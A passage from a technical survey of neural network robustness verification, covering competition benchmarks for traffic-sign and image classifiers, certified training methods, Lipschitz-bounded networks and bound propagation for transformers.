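| 15 | 9 of 9 | 2.3 s | 8 | 0 |

PyRAT found only one counterexample, at radius 10, and α,β-CROWN had found one for the same instance in under a second. Apart from the two slow successes, α,β-CROWN found every counterexample in less than six seconds. Postovan and Erașcu wondered whether more time would settle more instances. The 2026 times suggest that a moderately longer limit would settle a few at most, since the search was usually very quick when it succeeded.

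The 45 instances cover only nine images, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent tests would be. A counterexample at radius 3 is also a counterexample at 5, 10 and 15, so a single weakness can account for four falsified instances. All nine images have a counterexample within 5 levels, eight of them within 3 levels and one within 1 level. The critical ε of every image is therefore below 5/255, or about 0.02.

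Three images per network are too few to estimate certified accuracy. Even if all three fail at radius 5, up to 63% of a network's images could be robust at that radius, at the 95% confidence level. Pooling all nine images lowers this limit to 28%, but treats three different networks as one. The benchmark does show that highly accurate binarised sign classifiers can be fragile at radii of a few levels, but not how common that fragility is.

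The open instances at radius 1 may well be false too. Under the more lenient rules of 2025, α,β-CROWN left only two of the 45 instances open, so it must have falsified at least seven of the nine at radius 1. If most of those counterexamples were genuine, the lack of proofs is little evidence of how strong the verifiers are, because there may have been hardly any true properties to prove. A fairer test of their ability to prove robustness would need smaller radii or networks trained to be robust.

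### A sign detector with two inputs

Another benchmark in the competition, CCTSDB-YOLO, covers traffic-sign detection. CCTSDB is a Chinese collection of road scenes, and YOLO is a family of networks that locate and label objects in a single pass. The benchmark has 39 instances and two networks with about 100,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all 39 instances in 2025, as did Vibecheck and NNV in 2026. Each of the four tools proved 11 properties and falsified 28.

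PyRAT settled only one of the binarised instances in 2026 and NNV settled none, but both handled the instances here easily. These networks are smaller and use ReLUs, but the most important difference is probably that only two inputs vary in each query. A verifier can therefore split the input box into small pieces, as it can for ACAS Xu, instead of splitting neurons.

A network that reads a full image can be easy to verify if the query describes the allowed changes with one or two numbers, such as an angle or a position. The results therefore don't mean that detectors are easier to verify than classifiers. Ladner and colleagues do not describe what the two numbers control in CCTSDB-YOLO, so it is unclear what its 28 counterexamples would correspond to on a road.

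### Fully connected networks on GTSRB

Bosman and colleagues searched for the critical ε of each image, the largest radius at which the network is still robust, rather than testing a few radii chosen in advance, as a competition benchmark does. They did this for four GTSRB architectures with three kinds of training, so their experiment was much larger than the competition's.

Two of the architectures are fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. One has 1,280 ReLUs and the other 6,144. Postovan and Erașcu cite earlier work on OccRob, a 2023 verifier for images with a covered patch. Its developers tested it on parts of GTSRB with fully connected networks of 70 to 1,300 neurons.

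Bosman and colleagues trained three versions of each network, one in the ordinary way and two on adversarial examples with a radius of 8/255. They made these examples with a single gradient step (FGSM) for one version and with PGD for the other. They then drew 100 training images and 100 test images, kept those that each network classified correctly, and ran α,β-CROWN on them with a limit of one hour per query.

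The search used 102 radii from 0 to about 0.4, in steps of 1/255. It starts in the middle and discards half of the remaining radii after each proof or counterexample, so seven queries are enough if none times out. The largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample should then be neighbours. A timeout does not show which half to discard, so the search has to try other radii and may end with a stretch of unsettled radii between those two.

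In the table, the proved radius is the largest radius with a robustness proof, averaged over test images. A radius of 0.004 is about one camera level. The last two columns cover training and test images together. The percentages in the final column are estimates based on the average running times that Bosman and colleagues report.

| ReLUs | Training | Test accuracy | Proved radius | Test images with unsettled radii | Timeouts | Share of queries |
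|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | ordinary | 80.0% | 0.008 | 25% | 70 | 5% |
| 1,280 | FGSM | 60.4% | 0.023 | 66% | 620 | 42% |
| 1,280 | PGD | 61.3% | 0.027 | 67% | 598 | 43% |
| 6,144 | ordinary | 79.4% | 0.007 | 63% | 291 | 20% |
| 6,144 | FGSM | 58.6% | 0.014 | 76% | 900 | 55% |
| 6,144 | PGD | 67.3% | 0.015 | 85% | 1,169 | 57% |

With ordinary training, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness up to about 2 levels on average. Adversarial training raised this to between 4 and 7 levels, but it lowered accuracy by 12 to 21 percentage points and made timeouts far more common. Part of the increase may be a selection effect, because each average covers only the images that the network classified correctly. The additional images that the adversarially trained networks misclassified may have been the least robust ones.

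The proved radius is also an underestimate, because the true critical value can lie anywhere between the largest proved radius and the smallest falsified one. For the larger network with PGD training, this gap averaged 0.029, almost twice the average proved radius. The smaller network with PGD training is harder to judge because two of its figures contradict each other. Bosman and colleagues report an average gap of 0.005, but two thirds of its images have at least one radius in the gap that was neither proved nor falsified, which would put the average at 0.0065 or more.

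Queries that timed out used almost all the computing time. There were 3,648 of them, and they took one GPU hour each, out of about 3,735 GPU hours for all six networks. The remaining 5,600 or so queries took just under a minute on average. As in the competition, queries tended to finish quickly or not at all. The timeouts clustered around the radius where an image stops being robust. At that radius the smallest margin is close to zero, so even a slightly loose bound fails to prove robustness, and counterexamples are rare.

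Bosman and colleagues hoped that the critical values would follow a standard statistical distribution. On MNIST, the values for 11 of 12 ordinarily trained networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. If the values for sign classifiers also followed this distribution, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate the share of images that are robust at any given radius.

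On GTSRB, the test rejected a log-normal distribution of critical values for both ordinarily trained networks. It did not reject one for the adversarially trained versions of the smaller network, and results were mixed for those of the larger network. Failing to reject is weak support for a log-normal distribution here, because each network had around 70 images and most of them had no exact critical value. Critical values did not differ significantly between training and test images, which is more useful to anyone planning such an experiment.

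### Convolutional networks on GTSRB

The other two architectures are convolutional and much larger. One comes from DeepGame, which Wu, Wicker and colleagues published in 2020, when few methods could give guarantees for networks of this size. DeepGame assumes that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant L, changing the image by a distance d changes each score by at most Ld. If the margin at one image is 1, every image closer than 1/(2L) gets the same label, so a finite number of checked images can cover a whole box. The guarantee depends on a correct L, and with thousands of pixel values the number of images needed is enormous unless L is very small. Wu and colleagues had made only their CIFAR-10 network available, so Bosman and colleagues rebuilt it for GTSRB. The rebuilt network has about 221,000 neurons.

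The other architecture, the 64 × 64 network from the binarised benchmark, has about 260,000 neurons. Bosman and colleagues retrained it without binarisation, so the sign function is no longer an obstacle to verification.

α,β-CROWN still proved almost nothing. For most images it could not confirm robustness even at the smallest radius above zero, 1/255. None of the queries timed out, but thousands ended in errors. The table also shows how many images in the whole test set kept the correct label under a PGD attack, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

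| Architecture | Training | Test accuracy | Correct under attack, 4/255 | Correct under attack, 8/255 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | ordinary | 92.7% | 26.6% | 12.9% | 564 |
| DeepGame | FGSM | 85.7% | 50.4% | 32.9% | 1,258 |
| DeepGame | PGD | 79.3% | 63.7% | 45.8% | 2,108 |
| Unbinarised benchmark | ordinary | 95.7% | 21.7% | 5.3% | 635 |
| Unbinarised benchmark | FGSM | 88.5% | 64.1% | 42.5% | 1,566 |
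| Unbinarised benchmark | PGD | 72.4% | 55.1% | 39.8% | 721 |

The errors were probably due mostly to a lack of memory. Bosman and colleagues name out-of-memory errors alongside timeouts as the main reason for unsettled queries. Their graphics cards had 11 GB each, less than half the 24 GB of the card that most teams used in the 2026 competition. Bound propagation stores coefficients that link the neurons in one layer to those in another, and with hundreds of thousands of neurons these can fill a small card's memory before any splitting begins. The queries ended in well under a minute on average, so this experiment doesn't show how long the proofs would have taken on a card with more memory.

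Verifiers would have had few robust images to prove on the ordinarily trained networks in any case. The unbinarised benchmark network correctly classifies only 21.7% of the test images under attack at 4/255, so binarisation alone doesn't explain why the competition's networks are so fragile.

Adversarial training left a wider range of radii undecided. In the DeepGame architecture, the average gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest falsified one grew from 0.016 with ordinary training to 0.048 with PGD training. Since the largest proved radius was usually zero, these figures are roughly the smallest radii at which counterexamples were found, about 4 and 12 levels. PGD training therefore made counterexamples much harder to find, but α,β-CROWN usually could not prove that none existed at smaller radii. For the unbinarised benchmark network with FGSM training, the attack gave an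 upper bound of 64.1% on certified accuracy at 4/255, while the accuracy actually proved was close to zero.

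## Deep convolutional networks and training for provability

In Bosman and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN proved almost nothing about convolutional sign classifiers with more than 200,000 neurons. In the 2026 competition, the same tool proved 350 properties of deep image networks, one of which has 138 million parameters. Size alone therefore does not determine whether a proof is possible. The number of pixel values that may change and the way the network was trained also matter.

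### Four tests of deep networks

The table gives the best tool's result on each of four benchmarks. α,β-CROWN was best on three of them, and on the fourth, TinyImageNet, Vibecheck settled one more instance than α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Values that may change | Average time limit | Proved | Falsified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
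| Simplified YOLO | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 | from one pixel upwards | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200. The three ResNets have 17 or 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The TinyImageNet network takes more pixel values as input than a 48 × 48 sign classifier and has more than four times as many classes, so neither input size nor the number of classes rules out verifying sign classifiers.

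However, Ladner and colleagues mention that CROWN bounds were used in training the CIFAR-100 networks, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary ResNets. On the other hand, both benchmarks leave out the images that plain CROWN could prove, so the proved share would probably be higher on the full test sets. Ladner and colleagues do not give the radius for either ResNet benchmark, so the results can't be converted into camera levels.

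On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in just over a second, while a proof often took 20 to 40 seconds.

The YOLO benchmark, like the traffic-sign detector in the previous section, concerns object detection, but here the whole image may change instead of two inputs. The network is a version of YOLOv2 with far fewer layers for extracting features. It divides a 52 × 52 image into a 13 × 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in all. The property holds if at least one box still reports the right object with confidence above a threshold. This requirement is lenient because the other 844 boxes may fail, and it does not rule out false detections elsewhere in the image. The designers also trained the network on adversarial examples. SuperSimple, which uses bounds without splitting, proved 8 of the 72 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 66.

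### What the VGG-16 proofs cover

VGG-16 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image database. Its input is a 224 × 224 colour image, or 150,528 values. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports robustness proofs for VGG-16 and the deeper VGG-19 on photographs of bell peppers. The proofs covered small sets of images partway between a photograph and an adversarial version of it.

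The competition's VGG-16 instances allow changes to randomly chosen pixels, but the published accounts disagree about how many. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the number ranged from a single pixel to "over 95k of the inputs". The organisers left out full-image changes because these caused a problem with the program that read the specifications. Ladner and colleagues describe a range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. But the 2026 benchmark still has its 2022 name and links to the 2022 files, so it is unclear whether any instance covers the full image.

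A few instances seem much harder than the rest. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds for nearly all of the first 15 and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds for each of the last three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved only the first 15, and Vibecheck solved one more. A jump in the number of changed pixels would explain this, but Ladner and colleagues list neither the pixel counts nor the radii. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN would have solved 15 instances instead of all 18.

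VGG-16's architecture shows why instances with few changed pixels are easy to verify. Each filter in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most nine positions in each of the layer's 64 channels, or 576 of its 3.2 million neurons. All the others keep a fixed value. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but each pixel contributes less to the final scores than it would in a small image. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that altered images one pixel at a time until the label changed. The attack had to alter more pixels to fool VGG-16 than a CIFAR-10 network, and analyzing each pixel took about 25 seconds for VGG-16, compared with 2 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network.

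The 18 proofs therefore provide little information about small changes to every pixel at once, which robustness proofs for sign classifiers usually cover.

### Why the parameter count misleads

About 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters are in one fully connected layer, but that layer has 4,096 ReLUs, so it adds few cases for a verifier to consider. The first two convolutional layers have only 38,720 parameters in total but feed 6.4 million ReLUs.

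The number of ReLUs can mislead too. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument. One construction handles each pixel value x separately. If the box allows values from p to q, the first layers compute

t + ReLU(p − x) + ReLU(x − q)

where t is a constant. Both ReLUs are off throughout the box, so the result is always t. The rest of the network receives the same input for every allowed image and gives the same scores, however many layers and neurons it has. Even interval bounds are exact here, and a proof takes little more computation than classifying one image.

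Another of their constructions shows how a tiny network can be hard. Two channels of a convolutional layer apply the same grid of weights, which gives a value s, but add different offsets. With offsets of 0.1 and −0.1, for example, a single pair could produce the margin

m = g + ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

where g is a positive constant. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is at least g for every image. Suppose s ranges from −1 to 1. The triangle relaxation then allows the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 0.405 when s = −0.1, although the true value of both is 0. The lower bound is g − 0.405, and the proof fails for any g up to 0.405. Two ReLUs are enough to defeat a relaxation that would succeed on the enormous network above.

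Errors in the bounds can accumulate with depth, and residual connections can make this worse for interval arithmetic. Suppose each block adds the correction −x/2 to its input x, which halves the range of values. Interval arithmetic treats x and −x/2 as unrelated, so it computes a range one and a half times as wide as the input's. The computed range is therefore three times too wide after one block and 3⁸ = 6,561 times too wide after eight, the number in the competition's ResNets. CROWN avoids this error because it treats linear steps exactly.

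Input size has no fixed effect on the bound either. CROWN's bound falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the pixel coefficients. If a larger image replaces each pixel with four copies, and each copy has a quarter of the original coefficient, the sum and the bound stay the same. But a larger image usually means more neurons and therefore more memory, and memory was probably the obstacle in Bosman and colleagues' experiments.

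### Training on interval bounds

Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. If m_j is the lead of the correct class over wrong class j, the usual loss for one image is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), where the sum runs over all wrong classes j

Certified training computes the loss from a lower bound on each lead instead of the lead itself. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the box, and reducing it pushes the lower bounds up. Interval bounds suit this purpose because they are quick enough to compute at every training step. Training normally begins at radius zero, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and increases the radius gradually. At the full radius, an untrained network's bounds are so loose that the easiest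 way to reduce the loss is often to make the network ignore the image.

The example network shows what such training can achieve. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a true minimum of 0.5 on the square and an interval bound of −1.5. Compare it with a network whose margin is

m = 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁)

The minimum is still 0.5, and the margin is nowhere lower than before, but the interval bound is now 0.5 as well. Intervals can prove this network robust at every radius below 1.25, its critical ε. However, the network no longer responds to x₂, so it would make more mistakes if x₂ had helped to distinguish other images. Certified training tends to reduce accuracy for much the same reason, because combinations of pixels that are useful for classification can also be hard to bound.

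### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Networks trained on interval bounds have often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter relaxations. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because a tighter relaxation penalises the network less for errors that exist only in the relaxation and so would seem to be the better basis for a loss.

Part of the explanation is that training needs a loss that changes smoothly. Suppose a neuron has input t + b, where t ranges from −1 to 1 and b is an offset that training can adjust. If the margin grows with ReLU(t + b), the verifier needs a lower bound on the ReLU. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 when b is zero or negative, which gives a bound of 0. When b rises just above zero, the rule switches the slope to 1 and the bound drops to about −1. The gradient on either side of the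 switch does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is 0 on both sides.

Optimising the slope, as α-CROWN does, would remove the jump in this example but require several extra passes for every image at every training step. Tight bounds also involve products of weights from many layers, so the effect of changing one weight depends on many others, which makes the loss harder to reduce.

Interval bounds are a poor choice on ordinary networks because they are loose. Training can remove much of this looseness, as it did for the relaxation bounds in Salman and colleagues' MNIST experiments.

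### Blending attacks with bounds

Interval training at the full perturbation radius tends to restrict the network more than robustness requires. Adversarial training restricts it less but leaves it hard to verify. Two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, are designed to restrict the network less than interval training while keeping it easier to verify than adversarial training does.

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) computes the loss from interval bounds on a small box that lies entirely inside the full one. These bounds are much tighter than those on the full box. For a full radius ε and a smaller radius τ, SABR first runs an attack within ε − τ of the image, then centers a box of radius τ on the worst point the attack found.

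MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − a) · (loss at the attack's worst point) + a · (loss on the interval bounds)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives interval training.

The comparison of the methods below uses the original example network with ε = 1. For SABR, τ is 0.2 and the attack has found the point (0.8, 0). For MTL-IBP, a is 0.1.

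| Method | Margin or bound used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.60 |
| SABR | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Interval training | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The true minimum is 0.5, so interval training penalises this robust network heavily, while the two blends penalise it only slightly more than adversarial training does.

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP gives a sound bound on the worst case, because SABR ignores most of the box and MTL-IBP gives most of its weight to an attack that may miss the worst input. A verifier checks the trained network separately, so any proof is still sound. But verification is harder for networks trained this way. Interval bounds alone often can't prove their robustness, so researchers use branch and bound.

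### What provability costs

The 2026 competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows the progress of this approach. Its designer used MTL-IBP to train six convolutional networks, based on the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture and a wider version of it. Two of the six are the CIFAR-10 networks used earlier to illustrate certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column of the table is certified accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy.

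| Dataset and radius | Width | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Correct images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 67% |
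| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 68% |

Good networks with ordinary training label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so training for provable robustness at a radius of two camera levels (2/255) lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points here. Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard network's ordinary accuracy by another 26 points and its certified accuracy by 31 points.

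The verifier also timed out less often at the larger radius. On a fixed network, a larger radius would probably cause more timeouts, but here the network changed too. Training at 8/255 probably made the network easier to bound, and this appears to have outweighed the effect of the larger box.

Extra width raised ordinary accuracy slightly in all three pairs, but its effect on provability varied. It more than doubled the timeouts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and made no difference at 8/255. On TinyImageNet it increased timeouts, but certified accuracy also rose by half a point. There was only one network of each kind, so the smaller differences could be due to chance in training.

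Only 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) timed out, but at 1,000 seconds each they took about 830 hours of computation. Ladner and colleagues argue that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

The designer chose 60 of these queries for the benchmark, ten per network, to provide a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had earlier settled 24 of them in under 100 seconds and 18 in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other 18. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per query.

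| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Settled, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the winner but no proofs. Its weaker hardware may explain part of the gap, but the result fits the expectation that networks trained on blended losses need more than a single bound. The designer deliberately included hard queries, so 38 out of 60 does not measure the share of ordinary test images that α,β-CROWN can settle. That share was 95% on the full test sets, with the longer time limit.

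The loss of accuracy could be quite different for traffic signs. Bosman and colleagues tested GTSRB networks with ordinary or adversarial training, so their results don't show what certified training would achieve. Signs are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs because their designers chose shapes and colours that are easy to tell apart, and this may leave more margin. But some speed-limit signs differ only in one digit, and a network that responds less to fine detail could confuse them.

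### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A different kind of network makes the search for a proof unnecessary. Its designers limit how fast the scores can change, and the margin at a single image then gives a guaranteed radius. The limit is a Lipschitz constant L, the most that any score can change per unit of distance, as in DeepGame. The label is safe as long as

m(x) > 2Lε

Most work on these networks measures distance with the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, both between images and between lists of scores. The factor 2 then becomes √2, because the lead over a rival is the difference of two coordinates of the score list. The guaranteed radius is

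ε = m(x) / (√2·L)

The program classifies the image once, takes the margin, and divides. Nothing can time out, and the work is the same for every image.

A ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying the constants of the linear layers gives a valid L for the whole network. For the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron. In the example network, this is 2 for both the first layer and the output layer. The output is already a margin, so no further factor is needed, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4ε, the same as the interval bound.

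The ℓ₂ norm gives a better bound on this network. The first layer rotates the square by 45 degrees, reflects it and stretches all distances by √2. The output layer's constant is also √2, so the two layers together have a constant of 2, and the margin at distance d from the centre is at least 2.5 − 2d. The margin equals this bound at (d, 0). The corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius ε lie at distance √2·ε, so the bound proves the box robust up to a radius of 0.88, slightly further than CROWN's 0.83.

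The corners are much further away in images. A 48 × 48 sign image has 6,912 pixel values, so the corners of the box lie √6,912, or about 83, times its radius from the center. Researchers often report ℓ₂ results at a radius of 36/255, and an ℓ₂ ball of that size around the image contains only ℓ∞ boxes with a radius below half a camera level. High certified accuracy under the ℓ₂ norm therefore can't be compared directly with the results in the table above.

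A Lipschitz constant also has to hold for all images, not just those in one box. In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful, so designers have to keep L small during training. Troxell and colleagues build deep convolutional networks in which each block multiplies ℓ∞ distances by at most λ < 1. After D blocks, a change of ε in the image has shrunk to at most λᴰε, times a constant for any earlier layers. With λ = 0.9 and 20 blocks, at most about 12% of the change remains, so extra depth makes this kind of network more robust.

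But shrinking also brings different signs closer together. Troxell and colleagues get a safe margin by adding a large constant to the correct class's score, which is fine for testing verifiers but would give nearly every image the same label. A useful classifier would need large weights at the end to separate the classes again, and these would cancel the gain from shrinking. Many practical designs therefore use orthogonal layers, which preserve ℓ₂ distances, as the example's first layer does up to a factor of √2. Orthogonal layers keep L at 1 without shrinking the differences between classes, but restricting every layer to be orthogonal still limits which functions the network can compute. LipShiFT applies Lipschitz bounds to a form of vision transformer.

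## Vision transformers

The networks in the previous sections consist mostly of linear steps and ReLUs. A vision transformer also multiplies parts of the image by one another and applies exponentials to the results, and both operations are hard to bound tightly. In the experiments below, the networks that process images with ordinary attention have at most about 700,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million in a standard vision transformer.

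### Patches and attention

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 48 × 48 sign image, for example, gives 36 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. A linear step turns the 192 numbers in each colour patch into a vector hᵢ, and the network adds a fixed vector that marks the patch's position. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) point out in *STR-Cert* that the linear step is equivalent to a convolution whose grid moves one patch at a time, so a verifier can treat it exactly.

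An attention layer then lets each patch draw information from all the others. Three linear steps turn every hᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer's output for patch i is oᵢ, computed from n patches as follows:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

The first line gives a score for how well the query of patch i matches the key of patch j, where d is the number of entries in the query. The second line applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line averages the values with those weights. If a patch shows the top of a digit and its query matches the key of the patch below, most of the upper patch's output comes from the lower patch.

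Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel. The layer adds their combined output to hᵢ and passes the sum through a small ReLU network. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its own standard deviation. That deviation depends on the image, so a verifier would have to bound a quotient of two uncertain numbers. Batch normalisation avoids this problem because its constants are fixed after training, so the step is linear.

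### What attention does to a verifier

A convolution multiplies pixel values by constant weights, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys and softmax weights by values, all of which depend on the image. A product of two uncertain numbers is not linear, convex or concave, so the lines that bound a ReLU do not apply to it, and every attention score is a sum of d such products.

The softmax weights also depend on one another because they share a denominator, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. A verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this dependence and can allow weights that add up to more than 1.

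Each attention head computes n² scores for n patches, so halving the side of the patches gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many scores. CROWN's backward pass also needs much more computation as the number of patches grows, because it has to track how the output at each patch depends on every other patch.

### Exact verification with exponentials

A ReLU network has a finite number of on/off patterns, so a complete verifier can in principle check them all. Networks that use exponentials lack this guarantee. Isac and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for networks with certain smooth activation functions, an algorithm that settles every verification query exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and exponentials. The logician Alfred Tarski had asked whether the latter algorithm exists, and the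 question was still open at the time. Attention raises the same difficulty because a softmax over two scores is the S-shaped sigmoid function of their difference.

Sälzer and colleagues studied transformer encoders, the type of transformer used for classification. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder in an idealised class, whether some input produces a given output. This result doesn't apply to vision transformers, because the idealised encoders accept inputs of any length, while a vision transformer takes a fixed number of patches.

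For sign classifiers, the practical obstacle is probably running time rather than computability. If the smallest margin in the box is above zero, a verifier that keeps cutting the box into smaller pieces will eventually prove robustness, provided its bounds become exact as the pieces shrink. If the smallest margin is below zero, the verifier will eventually find a counterexample. It can run forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero. But with 6,912 pixel values, reaching either result would take too long to be useful.

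One way to recover exact encodings is to change the network. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) mentions a 2023 exact method for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax. The method can't handle ordinary softmax, and the paper adds that exact methods in general do not scale to dense softmax attention.

### Planes for the products

The first verifier for transformers came from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It extends CROWN by bounding each product between two planes. Suppose x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y. Then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives

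xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so the backward pass can continue through it. The same argument with (uₓ − x)(u_y − y) gives a second valid plane, xy ≥ u_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓu_y, but the method always uses the first. Both planes have the same average error over the rectangle of possible x and y, and no other valid plane has a smaller one.

For softmax, it bounds each exponential between straight lines, adds up the bounds for the denominator, and treats the division as multiplication by a reciprocal.

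Shi and colleagues tested the method on transformers of one to three layers that label text reviews as positive or negative. Each model had four heads and vectors of length 256. They removed the division from layer normalisation, which made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. They allowed the vector for a single word to vary within an ℓ∞ ball. The table gives average radii for ten sentences from the Yelp review dataset.

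| Layers | Proved with intervals | Proved with planes | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Interval bounds are useless here. Adding a second layer shrinks the radius they prove by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrinks it by a further factor of about 300. The planes prove much larger radii, but these still fall from 27% of the last column with one layer to 3% with three. Part of the gap between the proved radius and the last column may be real fragility, since a smaller change that matches no actual word could also flip the label. The rapid decline with depth is more worrying, because the last column hardly changes as layers are added.

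They also reduced the computation needed to track every pair of positions by working forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On one set of smaller models, this combined method took 24 seconds and proved the same radius as a fully backward pass, which took about 180 seconds. A fully forward pass took about 15 seconds but proved a radius 18% smaller.

This saving depends on only a few input positions being uncertain, because the forward pass expresses every bound in terms of those positions. It works well when one word in a sentence changes. In the usual robustness query for a traffic sign, every patch can change, so much of the saving disappears.

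DeepT, a 2021 verifier, uses zonotopes instead of planes. Multiplying two zonotopes produces products of their shared unknowns, which DeepT must replace with new unknowns. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe DeepT as notably more efficient than the earlier plane-based approach but no better at certifying robustness.

### Choosing the plane to suit the query

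Two planes with the same average error can give very different bounds on the margin. Suppose the query and the key are both a single number t between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m(t) = 1.5 − t + t·t

The margin's true minimum is 1.25, at t = ½. A verifier that treats the two factors as separate numbers x and y has the planes xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1. Setting x = y = t, the first plane gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the margin and the second gives −0.5, so neither proves robustness. Any weighted average of two valid planes is also valid. A weight of ¼ on the first and ¾ on the second gives xy ≥ (x + y)/2 − 1. The margin is then at least 1.5 − t + t − 1 = 0.5, which proves robustness.

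Huang and colleagues give each product its own mixture and adjust the mixture weights by gradient descent to raise the bound on the margin, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes for ReLUs. They also tried planes that touch a curved surface below the product, but these worked less well than the mixtures and were sometimes worse than the fixed plane.

Their tests used text models of the same size as Shi and colleagues'. The mixtures certified a slightly larger radius than the fixed plane for most inputs. For three-layer models and ℓ∞ changes, the average radius rose from 0.0103 to 0.0112 on Yelp and from 0.0204 to 0.0210 on a set of film reviews. Each query took up to 100 seconds instead of up to 21.

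Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reach the same mixtures by another route. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, the higher of them at each point is

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

This is a tighter bound than either plane, but it isn't linear. Replacing the ReLU with its usual lower line, α times its input, turns the right-hand side into (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. The bound is sound for every α from 0 to 1, and α = ¾ gives the mixture in the example above. In this form, methods for choosing ReLU slopes can be used directly to choose α. One version of their verifier sets α to 0 or 1 by CROWN's usual rule, and a second optimises it.

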